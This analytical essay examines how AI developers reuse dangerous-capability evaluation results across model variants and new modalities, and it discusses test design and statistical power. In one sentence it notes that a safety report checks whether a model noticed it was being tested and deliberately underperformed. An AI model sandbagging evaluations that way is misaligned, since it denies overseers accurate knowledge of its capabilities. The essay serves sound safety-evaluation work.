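Two years later, OpenAI replaced its voice mode with GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini. Both can listen and speak at the same time, and they pass difficult requests to OpenAI's other models, which OpenAI calls delegation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company's Safety Advisory Group decided that neither model could plausibly reach the High level in any tracked category without delegation. OpenAI did not run its self-improvement evaluations, because both models were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on "several intelligence evaluations", which it does not name. It published no biology or cybersecurity scores for either model and did not say whether it had run those tests.

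It was reasonable for OpenAI to skip the self-improvement evaluations, because automating AI research takes long stretches of programming and the voice models cannot run code. OpenAI also relies on this limit in cybersecurity, noting that the models have little access to tools of their own. It plans to reassess the cybersecurity safeguards before adding tools.

Biology is harder to settle this way because the voice models can delegate to a flagship model, which gives callers its answers by voice. OpenAI says that the flagship's safeguards apply to any work passed to it and that automated monitors can end a harmful call. These protections reduce the chance that the system will help, but they don't measure how useful that help would be. Someone wearing gloves at a laboratory bench could ask about the next step without stopping work. This may be only slightly more convenient than reading the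 same answer on a screen, but OpenAI published no evaluation of the combined system that would show that.

OpenAI did test refusals with delegation switched on, to match the product. It built one set of tests from recordings by users who had agreed to share them, and another from synthetic speech. On requests about illicit behavior, the safety score rose from 0.74 with the old voice mode to 0.97 with GPT-Live-1 on the users' recordings, and from 0.63 to 0.97 on the synthetic speech. Part of this improvement comes from OpenAI building the tests from users' recordings around cases that the old models handled badly. A new model could score higher on those tests without being safer overall.

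Synthetic speech is too clean, which real recordings should fix. But OpenAI writes that it transcribes the recordings and then generates the model's response. If the model received the transcript instead of the audio, the test left out the noise and tone that distinguish real speech from synthetic speech.

The red teamers did work with the sound itself, testing impersonation, speaker identification, scams and distorted audio. They began with a version that had no safety training, then ran two further rounds. OpenAI reports that the model's behavior on voice cloning and impersonation already complied with its policies in the early testing. Dangerous-capability testing could likewise start with an early version that has no safety training and be repeated as the model changes.

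### How results pass from one Gemini model to another

Google ran a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations on Gemini 3 Pro, which became the reference for several later models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model reached none of the company's critical thresholds. It came closest in cybersecurity, where its results were enough to pass the alert threshold. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish.

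Some of this evidence already came from other versions. Google ran the full chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations on "a similar earlier version" of the model. Google found no material change in the final version's general abilities, then ran a limited set of extra tests on it as a precaution. Outside testers also worked with an earlier version. Google also considered preliminary results from a physical laboratory trial in which novices used Gemini 2.5 Pro and other pre-Gemini 3 models.

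A month later, Google released Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper model built on Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) states that Google can rely on Gemini 3 Pro's results because Flash is less capable. Flash gained no modality that Gemini 3 Pro lacked, so this is one of the easier cases. But by then Google had carried the laboratory evidence from Gemini 2.5 Pro to an early version of Gemini 3 Pro, then to the final version, and then to Flash. Each step looks small, but Google does not estimate the error at any of them, and the errors could add up.

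Google gives a more specific reason in its later cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) covers three models for translating and transcribing speech. Google compared them with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, then its most generally capable models, neither of which had reached a threshold. Google says its assessments found no meaningful new capabilities relevant to the thresholds and no material increase in performance. This reason is better than an appeal to overall ability because it concerns the dangerous domains themselves. But Google doesn't describe the assessments or give any scores, so readers can't tell whether they involved speech.

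The reference model does not have to be the one the new model was built from. The three audio models come from Gemini 3 Pro, but Google compared them with newer and stronger models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, an earlier card for Live Translate, used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reference in Deep Think mode, which uses more computation for reasoning. Using a newer reference makes sense because a recent model's results reflect more recent tests and elicitation.

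Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a general model. It reports advances in software engineering and agent work over Gemini 3.7 Flash, but no material increase in the domains covered by Google's framework, which include cybersecurity. Both could be true if the model improved at everyday programming but not at finding or exploiting security flaws. Cybersecurity scores for the two models would show whether that happened.

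A robotics model released in July received much more specialized training. Google made it by training Gemini 3.5 Flash on additional data about "embodied reasoning", which covers how objects move and relate to each other in space and time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes it as a model for robots that must understand their surroundings, coordinate tools and recognize whether a task has succeeded. It takes text, images, video and audio and answers in text, so it differs from Gemini 3.5 Flash mainly in what it learned rather than in which inputs it accepts.

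Google describes no critical-capability assessment in the robotics card. It reports that the model complies with content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, and that it improved on tests of following safety instructions and watching for danger to people. For other results, it refers readers to a release post and a technical report on safety. Google may have assessed the model against its thresholds without saying so in the card, or may have judged that the results for Gemini 3.5 Flash were enough. If it relied on those results, it did not explain why in the card, although it did for the audio models.

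Google's published tests of video output concentrate on content. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) covers a model that takes text, images, audio and video and produces video with sound. The card describes automated tests and red teaming by people and software, and it links to the Gemini 3 Pro safety report without stating a threshold result for Omni Flash. The model can also change what people say in an existing video, but Google is withholding this ability from release while it studies how to offer it safely. No test of Gemini 3 Pro would have revealed this ability, because Gemini 3 Pro produces only text.

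Google still publishes a full assessment when it develops a new flagship model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control, along with elicitation and testing by outside groups. One part covers whether the model noticed it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. Google organized the report by type of harm, not by modality, which makes sense for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Assessments of later image, audio or robotics models built on Argon could draw on these results, so it matters which modalities the tests used.

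This division of labor goes back at least to 2025, when Google told Fortune that it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". An AI governance expert warned that versions fine-tuned for fields such as coding or cybersecurity might then have no published results of their own, even though they can behave very differently from the original. OpenAI had meanwhile published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. The warning has proved partly right. Google has published cards for its variants, and several give a reason for relying on earlier results, but none of the Flash, audio, robotics or video cards described here includes a dangerous-capability score.

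### The argument for relying on earlier results

These cards each contain part of an argument that none of them sets out in full. Written as premises, it goes like this:

1. General ability tracks dangerous ability, so a model that is no more capable overall will be no better at dangerous tasks.
2. The new training adds no specialist skill that would help with those tasks.
3. The new modality removes no bottleneck for someone trying to cause harm.
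4. The developer tested the reference model with tools and elicitation comparable to what a malicious user of the new model could have.

If the reference model was below a threshold, it follows that the new model is below it too.

The premises correspond to the three gaps between a test and the ability that matters. Let R be the reference model, N the new model and T the threshold. The developer measured C(R, m₀, e₀) and wants to show that C(N, m₁, e₁) < T. General ability and specialist skill determine the version gap, with the reference model in the place of the earlier version. Bottlenecks determine the modality gap, and tools and elicitation determine the elicitation gap. The conclusion holds whenever

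version gap + modality gap + elicitation gap < T − C(R, m₀, e₀).

The premises can all be somewhat wrong if the reference model is far below the threshold, but there is almost no room for error if it is just below. Gemini 3 Pro had passed the alert threshold in cybersecurity but not in chemical and biological weapons. When Google relied on Pro's results for Gemini 3 Flash, it therefore had less room for error in cybersecurity, and its conclusion there depended more on the claim that Flash was less capable than Pro.

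The argument for relying on earlier evaluations of more capable models is strongest for a model like Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, which turns speech into text. Google had already evaluated two more capable models. Since models tend to do worse in speech, text tests of those models probably overstate the danger of the transcription model. Someone who wants help with a weapon also has little reason to ask a transcription model when a stronger general model is available.

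Reliance also leaves more effort for testing the models that need it most. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists 19 Gemini cards published or updated between November 18, 2025 and November 5, 2026. Nine of them, including those for Nano Banana 2.1 and Gemini 3.8 Audio, cover models specialized in images, sound or video. A full evaluation requires biologists, security specialists and outside testers, and a laboratory trial can take months. If Google repeated this work for every variant, it would have less time to test a new flagship, which is more likely to cross a threshold.

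The point about stronger alternatives depends on safeguards, because a malicious user might choose a weaker model if it refuses less often. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports that Google recently strengthened the safeguards related to severe risks. A specialized variant without those stronger safeguards could be more useful to an attacker even if it knew less.

### Where the argument breaks down

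General ability only roughly predicts dangerous ability. Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than the previous best Gemini model on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, and improved notably on questions about DNA cloning. Its score on the Virology Capabilities Test did not change significantly. If two biology tests can diverge within one release, a general benchmark is an even less reliable guide to either. Perception can diverge further from general ability. GLM-5.2, for example, narrowly lost to the much smaller Qwen3-32B on single-image tasks.

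Even a fairly reliable prediction method will sometimes fail if a developer uses it often. In an invented example, general benchmarks predict that a variant will score 44 on a dangerous task with a threshold of 60, and the prediction error has a standard deviation of 8 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the variant has about a 2.3% chance of crossing the threshold, which is two standard deviations above the prediction. A developer that makes the same judgment about nine variants, with independent errors, has a 19% chance of missing at least one that crosses (1 − 0.977⁹ ≈ 0.19). Variants of one model share most of their training, so their errors are probably correlated and the real chance would be lower. But a single reference model with a misleading score could lead the developer to wrong conclusions about all nine.

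Specialist training is the clearest reason not to rely on general ability, as the jump in protein-sequence skill between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 illustrates. OpenAI took this approach in biology, listing eight new risk tests for GPT-Rosalind-6 instead of relying on its general models' results. Specialist training is hard to recognize, however, when nobody has labeled it as dangerous.

Google trained its robotics model, for example, to recognize whether a physical task has succeeded. That skill is close to a known bottleneck in laboratory work, where novices often can't tell whether a step has worked. It might not transfer, because a contaminated cell culture looks nothing like a dropped cup, but the model card gives no evidence either way. Results from the base model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, can't settle the question because it did not have the extra training.

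A new modality can also help a malicious user without making the model more knowledgeable. A fast voice model can replace the human caller in telephone fraud, but a written test would show no change. With video, the malicious user's obstacle may be producing convincing footage of a real person, which is presumably why Google held back speech editing in Omni Flash. In both cases, the developer should compare what a person could do with and without the new model, because comparing the old and new models' scores on an existing test would miss the difference.

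Tests of a reference model that only writes can also miss what a model with image output can do, since some models can draw what they fail to describe. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* describes a model that builds on Gemini 3 Flash and produces pictures as well as text. The text-only answers of Gemini 3 Flash or Gemini 3 Pro can't show what this model can draw. Few dangerous tasks seem to depend on a drawing, but assembling equipment might.

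Either the new model or the reference model can be tested with better tools or elicitation. On a test of spoken conversations run by Scale AI, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 36.1% when set to think for longer and 26.8% at its minimum thinking setting. If a developer tests the reference model at the higher setting, as Google did when it used Deep Think for Live Translate, the comparison errs on the side of caution. But a developer that compares a new model at a low setting with a reference model at a high one could wrongly conclude that the new model is less capable.

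The robotics model was designed to coordinate tools, including robots. A hacking or biology test of Gemini 3.5 Flash covers what people could do with the robotics model only if the evaluators connected similar tools, or if such tools would make no difference. Developers can also add tools long after they publish a model's card. OpenAI's plan to reassess GPT-Live before giving it more tools is sensible, but it covers only the tools that OpenAI adds. Customers can connect a model offered through an API to their own software, and the developer has to allow for that when it chooses the reference results.

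## How can evaluators detect gains from another modality?

To decide whether a model is safe to release, an evaluator should test the version that will be released, using images or speech wherever they might help a malicious user. This test won't show whether training on images caused any gain. To find that out, a developer has to train a second model without the images, which costs far more. Most tests of dangerous capabilities have too few questions to detect a five-point gain, although a small test can show that a model is well below a threshold.

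### Four designs

| Design | What the evaluator compares | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a fixed test after every training stage | Successive versions | Version gap |
| Give the same items as text, images and speech | One version in different modalities | Modality gap |
| Fine-tune the released version on the dangerous domain | The released version before and after | Elicitation gap |
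| Train a control model without the new modality | The released version and the control | The part of the version gap that the new modality caused |

A safety decision depends only on C(v₁, m₁, e₁), the released version's score in the most useful modality with strong elicitation. An evaluator who can run only one test should therefore try to measure this score directly, by fine-tuning the released version on a small set of examples that include images and then testing it on new tasks with images. Measuring the gaps separately helps to explain the result.

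The easiest way to detect gains from another modality is to repeat a fixed test before and after training. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) does this with two models trained to reason better about spoken questions. Their accuracy on written questions rose too, by about 2.4 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and 5.4 for a version of Phi-4. The paper suggests that knowledge learned from speech strengthened the models' reasoning in text. The scores alone can't establish this, because the same exercises might have helped just as much in writing. But they do show that the earlier text results understated the models' accuracy after training.

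A control model can separate these explanations. If v_c is the control, the version gap has two parts:

- the effect of the new modality: C(v₁, m₀, e₀) − C(v_c, m₀, e₀);
- the effect of all the other training: C(v_c, m₀, e₀) − C(v₀, m₀, e₀).

Suppose a model's score on a written test rises from 48 to 55 during a training stage that includes images, and a control trained without the images reaches 53. The images then account for 2 of the 7 points.

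Evaluators can compare a model trained on images with a control model, but the result depends on what replaces the images in the control's training. *More Than Seeing* uses blank images, which show how much the pictures add to the text around them. Replacing the images with captions tests whether the same information in words would have worked as well. Replacing them with extra plain text, while keeping total computation the same, shows how much the developer could have gained by training on text instead.

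Knowing what caused a gain helps a developer predict which later training calls for a new test. If the images caused it, the developer should plan a full test after the next large stage of image training. If worked solutions caused it, a text-only stage with more of them should also be followed by a full test. The cause doesn't affect whether the current model is safe to release, because a model that scores 55 is equally dangerous either way.

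A full control roughly doubles the cost of the training stage. A developer can save money by starting two short runs from the same saved text version of the model, or by using a smaller model. But the effect of a modality may change with scale, so a small control gives only a rough estimate of the effect in a large model.

### One problem as text and as a picture

*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathLens, a set of 926 geometry problems, each available as a diagram and as a complete written description. Software generates both versions from the same formal list of facts, such as the size of an angle or which lines are parallel. The model answers the same question from either version.

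The researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and several models that others had made from it. The table gives the percentage of problems that three of these models solved:

| Model and training completed | From text | From diagram | Diagram minus text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.9 | 33.2 | −5.7 |
| OVR: fine-tuning on text | 66.2 | 38.7 | −27.5 |
| OVR: then reinforcement learning with images | 70.4 | 43.7 | −26.7 |
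| Vision-R1: fine-tuning with images | 35.2 | 26.8 | −8.4 |
| Vision-R1: then reinforcement learning with images | 48.6 | 36.0 | −12.6 |

Fine-tuning on text raised OVR's score by 27.3 points on written problems but only 5.5 on diagrams. Reinforcement learning with images raised Vision-R1's score on written problems by 13.4 points, a larger gain than on diagrams. An evaluator could not have predicted either result from the modality of the training data.

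A text-only retest could have missed most of the gain in another model, Revisual-R1. Its final training, which combined reinforcement learning on images and on text, raised its score by 6.6 points with diagrams but only 1.5 points with text. GLM-4.1V-9B's base model scored higher with diagrams (44.7%) than with text (40.0%), but after further training it scored higher with text (69.2%) than with diagrams (59.9%).

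The design also helps locate a model's weakness. Chung and colleagues asked short questions about individual facts in each diagram, such as which of two angles measures 50 degrees. If a model gets these wrong, it has trouble seeing the diagram. If it fails even with the written description, it has trouble reasoning. Some models passed both checks and still failed the full problem. For a laboratory task, an evaluator could likewise ask what a photograph shows, then give a written description and ask what to do next.

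Published images can give misleading results. After fine-tuning with images, Vision-R1 solved 34.3% of the problems with their original diagrams but only 26.8% with newly drawn ones, perhaps because it had adapted to the style of published diagrams. Evaluators should therefore make new images where they can.

These comparisons can't show that a training method caused a difference, because the models also differed in their data and settings. The researchers note that retraining one model with each method on matched data would isolate the cause, but they lacked the computing power to do this.

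Matched items are also hard to write outside geometry. For a companion set covering other kinds of images, Chung and colleagues started with about 2,000 existing problems and ended with 107. They discarded many because a model could solve them without the image or without reasoning, and others because nobody could describe the necessary details completely.

Printing written questions as images is much easier. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) did this with 15 models, and counted only the questions that a model could transcribe perfectly. The most consistent model, GPT-5-mini, gave the same answer to the text, image and mixed versions of a question only 90.7% of the time. Most models did better with text, but there were exceptions, such as the small model InternVL3-2B, which solved 33.3% of newly written equation problems from images and 14.0% from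 text.

The researchers also counted the problems a model solved in at least one format. Phi-4 solved 76.5% of a set of grade-school math problems in text and 85.9% in at least one of the three formats. The higher figure matters if a malicious user can try several formats and recognize a correct answer, though some of the increase may come from having three attempts. However, printed questions mainly test reading, so they can't replace photographs in a test of whether a model can recognize contamination.

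*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added sound. One task matches a video of a tennis player hitting a ball three times with a recording of three hits and the words "3 times". The model doesn't have to count when it is given the text, so a lower score with video or sound may reflect poor perception. For the same reason, novices should write the text descriptions in any test of how much a model helps novices.

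### Separating ability from refusal

A model may refuse a request in one modality and answer it in another, which can look like a difference in ability. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of change in *CSR-Bench* with paired text-only controls. Each item combines a picture with a question, and a model must consider both to judge whether the request is harmful. For the control, the researchers had Gemini merge the picture and question into one written sentence.

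They published comparisons for 13 models. Twelve responded less safely with the picture, by as much as 13.8 points, while the other responded 4.7 points more safely. All 13 were less likely to answer harmless requests when these came with pictures. The smallest of these drops was 1.0 point, or about three of the 296 requests, which could easily be chance. Part of the safety gap may come from the rewriting, since a danger stated in a single sentence is easier to notice.

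None of these scores measures dangerous ability. To measure it, evaluators should compare modalities on a helpful-only version of the model and check that it rarely refuses in any of them, because training that removes refusals in text might leave some in place for images.

### How many questions are enough?

A small rise in a score may be chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions an evaluator needs to detect a change of a given size. With the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, it simplifies to

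n ≈ 7.85 × V / δ².

Here δ is the size of the change and V measures how much the results vary from question to question. Suppose a model's true score rises from 50% to 55%, so δ = 0.05. If each version answers a different random set of questions, V is about 0.50, and the evaluator needs about 1,570 questions for each version.

The evaluator needs far fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which version is better. V is then the share of questions on which the results differ, minus δ². If the results differ on 20% of the questions, V is 0.1975 and about 620 questions are enough. With only 100 shared questions, the evaluator can reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more.

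Real dangerous-capability tests are often closer to 100 questions than to 620. The table assumes that two versions answer the same questions and that 20% of their results differ:

| Test | Questions | Smallest reliably detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, a general test | About 12,000 | 1 point |
| Virology Capabilities Test, in the version Reflection AI describes | 279 | 7 points |
| Its questions that need an image | 172 | 9 points |
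| Its text questions | 107 | 12 points |

The virology test could not reliably detect a gain as small as the 1.7 points that Kimi K2.5 made on MMLU-Pro. The hardest cybersecurity tests are even smaller. Google's newer set had 13 challenges, too few for the formula. A new version of a model would have to solve every challenge the old one solved, plus at least six more, for the difference to be statistically significant.

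The number of questions needed also depends heavily on how often the results differ, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) points out. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) includes comparisons in which 2.5% to 7.5% of results differed. If 5% differed, the full virology test could detect a change of about 4 points. Comparisons between modalities can be much noisier, since a model may solve different questions in each. If a third of the results differed, the same test could reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more.

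Asking each question several times helps evaluators detect smaller gains, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable change from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Adding a new question improves precision more than rewording or reformatting an existing one. *XModBench* has 61,320 questions, but they are 10,220 items in six arrangements each, and a model's answers to the six versions of an item are likely to be related. Ignoring this can make a result look far more precise than it is. On one reading test, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the simple estimate, which treats the answers as independent.

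An average across tasks can also hide which tasks a gap comes from. In *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning*, leaving out the task about who is telling the truth put one model 1.9 points ahead in speech and shrank the other's gap from 13.1 points to 3.9. Evaluators should report each task separately, even though each score is less certain because it rests on fewer questions.

### Costs and safety margins

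Testing every version in every modality may be impractical. Five versions, three modalities and four dangerous domains would require 60 evaluations. Even if nothing had changed, about three of them would show a significant difference by chance at the 5% level.

Studies with human participants are the most expensive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon ran on an unreleased model. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants, who planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks with or without the model. Sixty-seven experts graded the plans, and each plan received four to six gradings.

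Even so, each group in each domain had only 35 to 49 people. With two groups of 45, researchers can reliably detect only a large difference, about 0.6 standard deviations, and detection is less reliable if they compare many measures. To add a group that could send the model photographs, they would need to recruit dozens more people per domain, and they might still miss a moderate benefit.

However, developers don't need a human study for every version. They can run automated tests on each one, in every modality it accepts, and save expensive human studies for versions whose scores rise or come close to a threshold. A significant rise in one of 60 automated tests would be a reason to run a larger test but wouldn't be conclusive by itself.

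A safety margin makes small tests more useful. If the released version answers half of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of 5 points, so the evaluator can be about 95% confident that its true score is below 58%. That puts it under a threshold of 60%, though the same test could not reliably detect a five-point rise. The margin must also allow for whatever the test left out. If images and better tools could together add another 11 points, a score of 50% is too close to the threshold, because the gain would raise it to 61%.

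Google has used a margin to decide how often to test. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report, states that results on the company's cybersecurity evaluations reached an alert threshold set below the critical one. Google then planned to test cybersecurity capabilities more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

### Do cheap screening tests work?

The evidence for inexpensive screening tests is mixed. One of the least expensive measures is pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. According to the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan's examples include Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133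 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Loss might therefore reveal a gain from images used in pretraining, but it would not reveal one from visual reinforcement learning.

A general capability index reflects later training, but it would barely change if a model improved only at interpreting laboratory photographs, because it reduces ability to a single number. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that such an index puts models and benchmarks on a common scale, so developers can estimate a model's score from whichever benchmarks they have run.

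Questions about the dangerous domain itself are more relevant, but they can raise false alarms. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that the model knew more about cybersecurity than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but was no better at practical hacking challenges. In Gupta and colleagues' study, experts judged that the model gave expert-level instruction in all four domains, but the model materially improved participants' plans only in the radiological one. If Amazon had screened domains using the experts' judgments, it would have flagged all four, three of them unnecessarily.

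False alarms waste money, but missing a real gain is worse because evaluators then never run the full test. Similar tests tend to rank models similarly. Across eight models, Chung and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.86 between MathLens and two established visual mathematics tests, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation with a third, MathVision, was 0.67.

But a screening test has to detect the effect of a particular training stage, which is harder than ranking different models. MM-Eureka, a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 1.8 to 4.8 points higher than the original on the three established tests but 1.9 points lower on MathLens. If tests of visual mathematics can show opposite effects from the same training, a general benchmark provides weak evidence that a dangerous skill has not improved.

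No published study appears to have measured how often cheap screening tests miss a dangerous gain from a new modality. Developers could estimate this from past models that have had both screening and full tests. They could also run full tests on a random sample of versions whose screening tests show no change. If full testing repeatedly revealed gains in that sample, developers would know their screening was inadequate.
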